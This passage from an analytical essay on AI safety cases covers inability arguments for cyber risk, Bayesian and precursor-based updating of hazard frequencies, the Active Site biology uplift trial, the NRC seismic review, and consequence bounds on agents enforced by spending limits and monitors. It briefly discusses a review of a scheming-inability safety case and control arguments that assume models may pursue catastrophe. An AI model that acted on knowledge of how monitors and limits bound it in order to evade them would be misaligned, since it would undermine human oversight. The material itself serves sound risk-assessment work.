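An inability argument fails in a different way. The best-known template is *Safety case template for frontier AI*, in which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to create unacceptable cyber risk. They start with the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their example, the developer claims that the AI cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national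 infrastructure. The non-expert might be a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spare, while the apprentice has one to three years of professional experience.

The developer then tests this claim with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity. The template has two sets of hacking exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them, each with pass marks for different levels of attacker. If the model scores below the apprentice mark on both, even with the best available prompts and software, the developer concludes that the model can't raise a non-expert to that level. This conclusion also requires evidence that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the pass marks match what real apprentices can do, and that the testers tried hard enough.

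In the terms of the uplift model, an ideal inability argument claims that the success curves with and without the AI are identical. Uplift is then zero for any *a* and any *D*, so the argument withstands any revision to the number of attackers, even one that raises attempts from 40 a year to 40,000. A revision to capability can defeat it, because its claims are binary. Once the model reaches the apprentice mark, the central claim is false, and the case gives no estimate of how much risk the model now adds.

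Goemans and colleagues' own template falls short of this ideal because they define uplift as a rise to a higher skill level. This definition excludes the serious harm an AI would do by letting existing apprentices attack ten times as often, since no one would move up a level. They acknowledge this gap and call for research on it.

The safety case fails suddenly partly because it relies on a pass mark. It becomes invalid when a model moves from just below the mark to just above it, even though the model is hardly more dangerous. But the outcomes that matter, such as completed attacks, can also jump. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. Two models released in April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, averaged about 22 steps, only about six more,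 but finished two and six times out of ten, respectively.

They propose that a developer should have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks is statistically distinguishable from zero. Under the test they chose, one success in ten trials is enough. A score of zero is weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because a model that completes one attack in twenty would still fail all ten trials about 60 percent of the time. Success also kept rising with the computing budget, so a model that fails at the set budget might succeed with a larger one.

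Inability claims can soon become false. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models' average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete expert-level tasks. These averages are for models working alone, so they don't show when a non-expert with AI help reached apprentice level. Still, a developer who relied on inability at that level in early 2024 would have needed another argument within about two years. A cautious pass mark, which Goemans and colleagues recommend, would give earlier warning, but the inability argument would also fail sooner.

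Such an argument can also fail without any growth in capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind had argued that such harm requires both awareness of its situation and a talent for stealth equal to the best humans', and that the model did not have both. The reviewers answered that ordinary errors had caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. If severe harm requires less than DeepMind thought, the safety case was invalid from the start. The reviewers also pointed out that DeepMind was trying to build some of the abilities whose absence the case depends on, because they make products more useful.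 They wanted the case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

### What happens after the failure

When an inability argument fails, the natural replacement is an argument from safeguards, which is where Clymer and colleagues' example begins. That argument needs red-team results, an estimate of attempts and a plan for responding to jailbreaks, and a developer cannot produce any of these in a day. Until the new argument is ready, the developer has a model on the market without a valid safety case.

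Goemans and colleagues propose an emergency protocol for quickly taking the model offline when evidence shows that the safety case is failing. They acknowledge that harm may occur before monitors notice it and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. The protocol is also useless for open-weight models, since people who have downloaded copies will keep them.

A numerical estimate gives more warning than a qualitative threshold. If estimated uplift rises from $20 million to $30 million and then to $40 million, the developer can strengthen its safeguards before it reaches $50 million. Goemans and colleagues nevertheless chose a qualitative threshold for their template, because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably and that tying test results to a number would suggest more rigour than exists. Clymer and colleagues describe their model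 as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Even a developer that distrusts the $20 million estimate can learn from the model that errors in estimating success matter more than errors in estimating attempts.

As a middle course, Goemans and colleagues suggest that future work attach a probability to each claim in an inability argument. If an argument rests on ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. A diagram of true-or-false claims would hide this weakness. With probabilities attached, bad news about one test would lower confidence in the argument by degrees, instead of either having no effect or defeating the argument entirely.

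### The cost of too much caution

A developer could try to prepare for upward revisions by making every estimate pessimistic. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. They leave it to future work to design reliable evaluations that don't depend on heavy caution.

The arithmetic supports their warning, because the effects of cautious assumptions multiply. If the developer in the worked example doubles its estimates of attempts, damage and the difference the AI makes to success, estimated uplift rises eightfold, from a best estimate of $20 million to $160 million. The system would then fail by a factor of more than three, and a company that gets such results for every model will probably stop taking them seriously.

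Some caution is still reasonable because capability forecasts have often been too low. It makes sense to apply it mainly to the estimated chance of success with the AI, where each error has the largest effect. But raising that estimate alone by half, from 0.15 to 0.225 percent, would use up the developer's entire margin.

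## How is a hazard frequency re-estimated when new evidence arrives?

An analyst re-estimates a hazard frequency by weighting and combining the earlier estimate and the new evidence. For common events such as fraud, a year of records can outweigh the earlier estimate. The catastrophes in most safety cases have happened rarely or never, so the earlier estimate keeps most of its weight, and analysts look for indirect evidence such as near misses and laboratory trials.

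### Counting rare events

The standard method for counts is the gamma-Poisson update. The analyst assumes that events arrive independently at a constant but unknown rate (a Poisson process) and describes her uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters. The shape, *a*, works like a number of events already seen, and the weight, *b*, like the number of years spent watching for them. Her mean estimate is *a*/*b* events a year. After *n* events in *t* more years, it becomes

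(*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *t*)

Suppose an analyst starts with a shape of 0.6 and a weight of 200 years, which gives a mean of 0.30 percent a year. After two years without an event, the estimate is 0.6/202, which still rounds to 0.30 percent. Halving the original estimate would take 200 years without an event. If an event happens in the first year, the estimate rises to 1.6/201, or 0.80 percent, at the end of that year.

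A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of a low rate, because such a year is likely whether the annual rate is 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent. It favours the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.01, while a single catastrophe favours the higher rate by a factor of about five. A developer who cites two years of deployment without a catastrophe has therefore offered almost no evidence that the rate is 0.3 percent rather than 1.5 percent.

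The weight of the prior, the analyst's earlier belief, determines how far one event moves the estimate. The table compares three analysts who all start at 0.30 percent.

| Shape | Weight in years | After two quiet years | After one event in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 20 | 0.27% | 5.0% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 0.30% | 0.80% |
| 6 | 2,000 | 0.30% | 0.35% |

Nobody has 2,000 years of data on AI misuse, or even 20, so developers have to judge how much weight to give their existing estimate. Two developers who publish the same estimate today could differ by a factor of 14 after the first catastrophe because they chose different weights. Readers can't anticipate this difference if a safety case gives only the mean.

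The formula also gives an old year as much weight as a recent one, which is wrong if the rate is changing. A simple remedy is to shrink both parameters before adding new data. If the analyst halves them to 0.3 and 100, her estimate stays at 0.30 percent, but an event in the next year would raise it to 1.29 percent instead of 0.80 percent. Shrinking the parameters doesn't raise the estimate by itself, so an analyst who believes the rate is rising has to add the growth separately.

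When a hazard is growing, old data quickly becomes less useful for estimating its current rate. If the hazard doubles every year, last year's exposure counts as half a year at today's rate, and the year before counts as a quarter. The entire past, however long, adds up to at most one year. The long record of human-caused epidemics is still useful for estimating the part of the risk unrelated to AI, but it is almost no help in estimating the part that grows with each model.

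The formula also counts events with a common cause separately. If five groups attack hospitals in one month using the same leaked jailbreak, it counts five events, although they are closer to one observation of how often such a jailbreak appears.

### Near misses

Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for regulators to estimate their frequency from counts alone, so regulators also study events that could have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. A review group recommended such work in 1978, and the NRC began it shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

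NRC staff read inspection reports and the event reports that plant operators file. For each event that looks serious enough, they take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that further failures would have damaged the reactor core. If a storm cuts a plant off from the grid, for example, they estimate how likely the backup generators were to fail as well. The event counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. The NRC identified its most recent significant precursor in 2002, when several parts of the Davis-Besse plant had degraded at the same time.

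In 2024, nuclear plant operators filed 165 event reports. Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors to core damage (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). A count of core-damage accidents that year would have been zero.

An AI developer could use the same method. Suppose it expects ten near misses a year, such as a user who gets past every safeguard but gives up before doing harm, and estimates that 3 in 10,000 of them would end in catastrophe. The hazard frequency is then 0.30 percent a year. If the developer gives its expectation the weight of one year's data and then records 20 near misses in a year, its estimate rises to 15 near misses a year and the hazard frequency to 0.45 percent. If the developer had counted only catastrophes, a year without one would have lowered the estimate slightly.

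The calculation has two weak points. Twenty near misses may mean that misuse has doubled or that the developer has become better at detecting it. The 3 in 10,000 is much harder to defend than the equivalent nuclear figure. Nuclear engineers know which pumps and generators were still working after an incident, and they do not face an adversary. A person whose attack fails at one step may look for another way, with a better model next time. If capability rises, near misses may become both more frequent and more likely to turn into successful attacks, and an analyst who updates only the count of near misses will underestimate the change.

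The method also requires someone to collect the reports. The National Academy of Engineering says the programme mainly aims to estimate the risk from all operating plants together. Pooling reports makes sense when each plant has few incidents. AI developers could pool near misses too, but nobody would report the misuse of an open-weight model running on a private computer.

### Conditional forecasts

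Forecasters can also decide in advance how a piece of evidence would change their estimate. If *q* is the probability that AI gains some capability, then

overall risk = *q* × (risk with the capability) + (1 − *q*) × (risk without it)

A forecaster might put the overall risk at 0.3 percent a year, the chance that a capability arrives at 10 percent, and the risk if it arrives at 1.5 percent. The capability then contributes 0.15 percentage points of the overall risk, and the risk without it must be about 0.17 percent. If the capability appears, her estimate of the overall risk rises fivefold to 1.5 percent. If she learns that it will not appear, her estimate falls by less than half. The fall is nine times as likely as the rise and one-ninth as large, so on average she expects no change.

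The equation also shows whether a set of estimates is consistent. If someone estimates the risk at 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent with the capability, they cannot consistently put the probability of the capability above 20 percent, because the risk without it would have to be negative.

The 0.3 and 1.5 percent figures come from the July 2025 survey of biological risk, while the 10 percent is invented. The Forecasting Research Institute reported group medians, which may not satisfy the equation even when every expert's estimates do. The table shows three imaginary experts whose individual estimates all satisfy it.

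| | Chance of capability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| Expert B | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.30% |
| Expert C | 50% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.20% |
| Median | 50% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.30% |

Combining the first three medians gives an overall risk of 0.6 percent, twice the median of the experts' own answers. The equation applies to one person's beliefs, so a developer who wants to use such a survey for updating needs the individual responses.

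Conditional forecasts make it harder to explain away bad news, because the forecaster has already committed to an estimate for that case. But she based that estimate on the condition as worded, and the actual news may come with evidence that the test is a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, collected evidence of that kind in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic,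 Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79. With so few successes, its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

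Other results suggest some benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, knowing that completions were rare, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

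The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. Their median prediction was 12 percent success without language models and 27 percent with them. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. The 30 superforecasters had medians of 8 and 16 percent.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. By the institute's count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the institute wrote in its summary that most had lowered theirs.

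Whether a cut of one-third was reasonable depends on what the forecaster had expected. If 27 percent of novices could succeed with the models, about 21 of the 77 should have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would be around one in a million. The trial therefore refutes the median forecast. It is much weaker evidence against a true rate of 10 percent, which would produce four or fewer successes about one time in ten. Forecasters had good reason to cut their estimates if they had expected the models to transform what novices can do, but little reason if they had expected a modest effect. Many may have left their estimates unchanged because they had expected a modest effect.

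The trial also affects how to use the July 2025 survey, because the novices had access to o3, the model that had matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test. Someone who had raised their estimate to 1.5 percent because of that test would have had to reverse part of the increase when the trial showed how little of the model's knowledge novices could turn into finished work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Forty percent of the participants with access to language models never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

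These results are for models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn that they may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models, because both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, and would like to see such trials about every six months. He also thinks trials may understate real capability, since people and software developers take months to learn what a new model can do. However, the trial may overstate the risk in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

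The trial's success rate without AI should stay useful for longer than its 5.2 percent success rate with AI. METR counts this baseline among the trial's main contributions because experts had disagreed so widely about what novices can do alone. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 could reasonably start from the baseline when estimating success without AI, but could not reasonably use the 5.2 percent to estimate success with the new model. The baseline was also about half what the median forecaster expected, which raises the estimated uplift if the estimated risk with AI stays the same.

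The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how the forecasts would change if a repeat in 2026 produced larger effects. The median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.3 percent if about 5 percent of the group with language models succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. Risk rises less than proportionally, which is plausible because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill and because the institute's definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents. The forecasters' median prediction for the success rate with language models was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030, well below the two higher scenarios.

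### Conservative Bayesian inference

The gamma-Poisson update requires a complete prior distribution, which an analyst can seldom justify. She may have good grounds for being 99 percent confident that a safeguard fails on no more than one attempt in a thousand, but none for choosing a particular prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, she specifies only the beliefs she can defend, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and uses the one that is worst for the safety claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) traces the method to work by Bishop and colleagues in 2011 on safety-critical software.

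In the example, the worst distribution puts 99 percent of the probability at exactly 0.001 and the remaining 1 percent at certain failure. The mean failure probability is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

A failure probability of 0.011 is eleven times the 0.001 she was 99 percent confident in. If people attack the safeguard 40 times a year, 0.001 implies an average of one successful attack every 25 years, while 0.011 implies one about every two years and three months.

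Nearly all of the 0.011 comes from the 1 percent of doubt, so strengthening the claim to 99 percent confidence in 0.0001 would lower the worst-case mean only to about 0.010. If she instead keeps the original claim and can also defend 99.99 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.01, the worst-case mean drops to about 0.0012. For this purpose, a developer gains more from ruling out a gross defect in its safeguards than from showing that they are slightly better than it thought.

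Testing also helps, because a safeguard that is certain to fail cannot pass even one test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case distribution after a given record of successes and failures. This distribution concentrates the probability at a few points, mostly at the ends of the ranges the analyst specified. For the original example, the result gives a worst-case mean of about 0.0014 after ten tests without a failure.

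The improvement is so fast because the calculation treats the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allowed for doubt about this assumption when assessing a nuclear plant's protection system. They concluded that assuming independence can make such assessments extremely optimistic. At worst, the outcome of one test determines all the others, and a thousand successes then provide no more evidence than one. Red-teaming an AI system comes close to this if one team tries a thousand variations on the same attack.

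Salako and Zhao show that, when tests may not be independent, a long run without failures can in some circumstances justify less confidence than a run with a few. A perfect record may indicate that the tests are correlated, so that most of them add nothing, whereas scattered failures suggest that the tests were independent. Usually, though, each failure greatly increases the amount of further testing needed to support the same claim.

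A prior is conservative only with respect to a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad point out that the worst distribution for one claim about a system differs from the worst for another. A developer therefore cannot assume that a single pessimistic prior is conservative for every claim in the safety case.

### The American seismic review

American nuclear regulators have faced an upward revision of earthquake risk across a whole industry. Engineers had designed the country's reactors to withstand the largest earthquake suggested by each site's historical record. In the early 2000s, companies applying to build new reactors submitted updated earthquake models, and the US Geological Survey was revising its own. The NRC's *Issue 199* records that regulators had used a reference probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for shaking beyond the design level, based on 29 sites in the central and eastern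 United States. By 2004, the figure for those sites appeared to be 6 or 7 in 100,000. The danger had not grown, but the earlier estimate had been too low, mainly because it relied on poorer models of how the ground moves.

To find out what this meant for safety, the regulators needed two curves for each plant. The hazard curve is an exceedance curve with strength of shaking in place of damage. The fragility curve gives the chance that shaking of each strength damages the reactor core. If *h*(*s*) is the yearly frequency of shaking around strength *s* and *p*(*s*) is the chance of damage at that strength, the frequency of core damage is

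∫ *h*(*s*) *p*(*s*) d*s*

The table does the same sum for three levels of shaking at an imaginary plant. All the frequencies are per million years.

| Shaking | Chance of core damage | Earthquakes, old estimate | Earthquakes, new estimate | Core damage, old estimate | Core damage, new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong | 5% | 100 | 500 | 5 | 25 |
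| Extreme | 50% | 10 | 60 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | | | | 11 | 57 |

Core damage becomes about five times as frequent, even though moderate earthquakes, by far the most common, have only doubled in frequency. The operator cannot prevent earthquakes, but it can reinforce the plant. If reinforcement cuts the chance of damage to 1 percent in strong shaking and 20 percent in extreme shaking, the new total falls from 57 to 19.

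The NRC's *Generic Issue 199 (GI-199)* (2010) reports core damage frequencies for 96 reactors, which staff estimated by combining each plant's fragility with three sets of hazard curves, from 1989, 1994 and 2008. At a number of plants, the estimated frequency had risen by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, enough to require further study. But no plant's total exceeded 1 in 10,000 a year, so the plants had enough safety margin to absorb the increase, and the regulators saw no immediate concern.

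The size of the revision depended on which of two earlier studies, both accepted by the regulators, was used for comparison. At many sites, the 2008 hazard estimates were higher than those of 1989 but similar to, and sometimes lower than, those of 1994. Information about fragility was also poor. About two-thirds of the plants had only checked that they could survive an earthquake of a chosen strength, without estimating how likely damage was in a stronger one. The NRC staff acknowledged that they could only roughly estimate the remaining margins, which might be shrinking as new hazard estimates came in.

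The Fukushima accident in March 2011 may have prompted the NRC to act on this work sooner. A year later, the NRC asked the operators of every American plant to re-evaluate its seismic hazard with current methods. It compared the new estimates with each plant's design and eventually required full seismic risk assessments for 18 sites, due between 2017 and 2019. Meanwhile, operators at 34 sites did a faster check of the equipment most important for protecting the core, and 15 plants were modified. The process took more than 14 years from the first internal memo in 2005 to the last deadline.

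That pace was tolerable because earthquakes were not becoming more frequent while the engineers worked. An AI developer could also estimate how often each kind of attacker, from amateurs to governments, will target its model, and combine this with the chance that its safeguards fail against each. But AISI revised its estimate of cyber progress within three months, and a study lasting years would describe models that nobody uses anymore. The two estimates are also not independent, because people who hear that a model is easy to jailbreak may choose it for that reason, whereas an earthquake is no more likely to strike a weak plant.

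### Asking for the total or building a model

All of these methods need some expert judgement, and researchers disagree about what to ask the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked directly for the quantity of interest, in its case the yearly chance of an epidemic. Others divide the path to harm into steps, estimate each one and combine the estimates. Barrett and colleagues did this for cyber attacks, and GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does it for bioterrorism with a six-parameter model, based on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

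Supporters of modelling argue that people reason better about narrow questions, such as whether an attacker with a given AI model could move from one computer to the rest of a network, than about broad ones, such as the total damage from cyber attacks next year. With a risk model, analysts can also see where an estimate came from. If a new AI system doubles the chance of success at one step, they can change that number and recalculate, whereas a panel that gave only a total would have to meet again.

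Critics reply that experts can agree on narrow questions and still disagree about the total. If they accept every input but reject the result, they must disagree with the structure of the model, which the organisers chose. That structure may leave out important effects. A profitable kind of attack attracts more attackers, while rising losses lead companies to spend more on defence, and attackers run out of easy targets. Barrett and colleagues' models omit these effects because they treat inputs as independent and defences as fixed. An expert asked for the total can allow for them, even if she could not write down how.

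Modellers can reply that experts who hear a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, so some of the spread in their answers comes from misunderstanding. A narrow question at least makes it more likely that they are estimating the same thing.

When a model multiplies its inputs, six inputs that are each too low by a factor of two make the result too low by a factor of 64. If the errors are independent, many cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor closer to five or six. The errors are unlikely to be independent when the same underestimate of AI capability affects several inputs.

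The Active Site forecasts are useful evidence in this dispute. The virologists estimated how many novices would finish three laboratory tasks, a narrow question close to their own work. Their median answer for novices with language models was 40 percent, almost eight times too high, so narrow questions are evidently not always easy. But the researchers could show within months that the answer was wrong, and nobody can do that for a 0.3 percent chance of an epidemic. Being able to test and correct some of a model's inputs is a good reason to build one, even if its first total is no better than an expert's guess.

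The experts' direct estimate is still worth collecting as a check. If a model gives 0.05 percent a year and the experts who supplied its inputs think the total is 0.5 percent, they probably have in mind a route to harm that the model leaves out. The analyst should ask them what it is before using either number.

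## How can a safety case rest on a limit to the damage?

A developer who cannot forecast how often something will go wrong may still be able to show that no single event can cause more than *C* in damage. This limit is called a consequence bound.

The exceedance curve shows why such a bound survives a higher frequency. Let *λ* be the hazard frequency and *q*(*d*) the share of events that do more than *d* in damage. The expected number of events a year above *d* is then

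*N*(*d*) = *λ* × *q*(*d*)

If *λ* rises tenfold, so does every point on the curve. A consequence bound amounts to the claim that *q*(*C*) is zero, and if that claim is right, the curve stays at zero at *C* when *λ* rises.

The developer still has to show that the scope includes every event that matters, that something limits the damage from each event to *C*, and that *C* is tolerable. Whether *C* is tolerable often depends on how frequently the events occur, as well as on a value judgement. A company that can tolerate losing $80,000 once a year may not be able to tolerate losing it every week.

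### What can set the limit

What a system can access is one limit on the damage it can do. If an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as making purchases or running programs, can use only one account and that account holds $50,000, it can lose at most $50,000 from that account, however capable it is.

Time can also set the limit. If damage builds up no faster than a rate *r*, and someone always stops it within a time *t*, the loss is at most *rt*. When the total within reach, *S*, is also limited, the bound is the smaller of the two:

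*C* = min(*S*, *rt*)

Here *t* has to be a maximum, though developers may be tempted to use an average. Suppose monitors take four days on average to stop a misbehaving agent, and are no more likely to catch it on its tenth day than on its first. About 8 percent of incidents will then last longer than ten days, and there is no upper limit on how long one could last. A spending permission that expires after four days sets a maximum, as long as whoever renews it first checks what the agent has been doing.

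Some damage happens too fast for a time limit to help. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so the limit on damage has to come from what the target can withstand or recover from. If the company copies the database every night to a place the agent cannot reach, it loses at most one day's work to a deletion, plus the time and money it spends restoring the copy.

### One incident and a year of incidents

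Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 a day, and its monitors detect and stop any misuse within four days. If spending is the only way the agent can do damage, one incident costs at most $80,000. The company expects two incidents a year, which would cost at most $160,000. The board will tolerate $100,000 per incident and $500,000 a year.

New evidence then raises the forecast to twenty incidents a year. The claim about a single incident is still true, because each one costs at most $80,000, but the claim about the year fails because twenty incidents could cost $1.6 million.

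The company needs a limit that applies across incidents to cap the annual total without a forecast. It already has a weak one, because an agent that misbehaved every day could not spend more than $7.3 million a year. Cutting the allowance to $500,000 a year would meet the board's limit but leave the agent less than $1,400 a day for all purchases, including legitimate ones.

The company could instead withdraw the agent for the rest of the year once monitors find a third incident. Three incidents cost at most $240,000, whatever the forecast.

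| | Two incidents a year | Twenty incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one incident can cost | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Most that the year can cost without a withdrawal rule | $160,000 | $1.6 million |
| Most that the year can cost if the third incident ends use | $160,000 | $240,000 |

Under this rule, an upward revision means more lost service for the company. If incidents arrive at random at an average rate of two a year, it would have to withdraw the agent in about one year in three. At twenty a year, the third incident would come after about eight weeks on average. Managers would then want to restart the agent with a fresh count, but doing so would remove the cap. A company with several agents would also have to apply the spending limit to all of them together, since they might fail at the same time.

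### The maximum credible accident

Early nuclear regulation relied on a limit of this kind. In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build a reactor in the United States had to describe the "maximum credible accident" and the radiation doses it could cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission records that the companies' assumptions varied widely. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, set common limits in *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962).

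An applicant had to assume a release of radioactive material at least as hazardous as that from any accident "considered credible". The reactor needed an exclusion area large enough that a person standing on its boundary for the first two hours after the release began would receive no more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. The exclusion area had to be surrounded by a zone with few residents, large enough that a person at its outer edge would receive no more than the same doses while the whole radioactive cloud passed. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than the outer edge of this zone.

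DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, worked through an example for a water-cooled reactor. In the example, a major coolant pipe breaks completely and the fuel melts. All of the noble gases, half of the halogens (which include iodine) and 1 percent of the solids among the fission products escape into the reactor building. Half of the iodine sticks to surfaces inside, and the building leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day. With assumptions about weather and breathing, engineers could calculate the dose from the leak at each distance and find where it fell to the limit.

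The calculation does not use the frequency of pipe breaks. If engineers had learned that pipes broke ten times as often as they thought, the boundary would have stayed where it was, but they might have had to reconsider the dose limits. The 25 rem figure matched a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers, but the commission used it as a reference value for accidents of exceedingly low probability and denied that it was an acceptable emergency dose for the public. DiNunno and colleagues wrote that nobody could treat the dose values as independent of the likelihood of serious accidents.

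The Atomic Energy Commission also conceded that accidents worse than the usual "upper limit" were conceivable, though highly improbable. It required reactors to be a certain distance from towns partly as a precaution against such accidents. If an accident in one reactor could affect another at the same site, applicants had to assume that all the connected reactors released their material at once, unless they could justify assuming less.

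### Why nuclear regulators added probabilities

The limit on damage from a reactor accident depended on the containment building. Engineers lost confidence in it in 1966, when experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that a molten core might melt through its vessel and breach the containment (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". Afterwards, he said, the industry had to argue that a severe accident was possible but so improbable that reactors were still safe.

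A 1957 study estimated that a major accident with failed containment could kill 3,400 people. An unpublished update in 1965 raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000, because reactors had become larger. Some of the regulators' advisers wanted stronger containment, which might have restored the limit on damage. The commission instead softened its containment requirement and relied more on emergency cooling, which was supposed to make a meltdown too unlikely to be credible. The safety case then depended on a meltdown being unlikely, and regulators needed a way to estimate how likely it was.

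There were other reasons to want probabilities. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought it arbitrary to regulate by a few selected accidents. In 1967 he proposed a limit covering the whole range of accidents, with larger releases permitted only at lower frequencies. Concentrating on the worst accident also drew attention away from smaller ones. The Reactor Safety Study's draft estimates in 1974 put the probability of a serious accident at one in 17,000, far above the one in a million that many had assumed. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. The study's calculations had serious flaws, as Wellock acknowledges, but it identified weaknesses that contributed to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

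The purchasing agent could have the same problem. A company that studies only the $80,000 incident might overlook hundreds of overpayments, each far below the limit, that together cost more over a year.

### Removing the means of harm

A containment building surrounds a hazard but doesn't reduce it. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, argued in the 1970s that it was better to have less of the hazard to begin with. His approach, inherently safer design, favours smaller stocks, less dangerous chemicals and milder operating conditions over added alarms and valves. A plant that keeps five tonnes of a toxic gas cannot release fifty, and establishing that limit doesn't require knowing how often its valves fail.

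Idaho National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, takes a similar approach to cyber attacks on infrastructure. Its *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) assumes that a skilled and determined attacker "can and will" get into any network he targets. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) specifies that this attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and can pay for whatever he needs. An organisation using this method lists the events that would harm it most, such as a power cut that costs more than $1 million to repair, and ranks them by impact. At this stage it gives little attention to how likely an attack is.

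This assumption makes the analysis robust to worse forecasts because it already sets the attacker's chance of getting in at one, and no revision can raise it further. An AI developer could make the equivalent assumption that every user has a working jailbreak.

The organisation then looks for what the laboratory calls "protections", measures that make it impossible to cause the harmful outcome by cyber means. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank that would cause a serious accident if it overflowed. A computer controls the pump that fills the tank, but a separate float switch physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid rises too high, so an attacker who has taken over the computer cannot overfill the tank. "Mitigations" help the organisation detect an attack, respond to it or recover from it, but they cannot rule the outcome out. In the purchasing example, a daily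 limit that the bank enforces is close to a protection, while monitoring is a mitigation. The $80,000 bound needs both, so it is no more reliable than the monitoring.

Protections have a limited scope. The float switch, for example, doesn't help if someone walks up to the tank and disables the switch itself. Likelihood also still matters when the organisation decides what to fix first, since the method suggests considering which attacks are easiest and which criminals have already used. But an error in those judgements would only put the work in the wrong order, and the switch would still cut the power.

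### Agents and dangerous knowledge

Clymer and colleagues (2024) use the term "control argument" for an argument based on a limit on what an agent can do. They recommend assuming that some users and models will pursue the best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, which is close to the laboratory's assumption about attackers.

A limit to the damage is easiest to state for an agent with narrow permissions, and much harder when the danger comes from knowledge that a model gives people.

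| | Purchasing agent | Chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| What is within reach | One account | Whatever the user can obtain |
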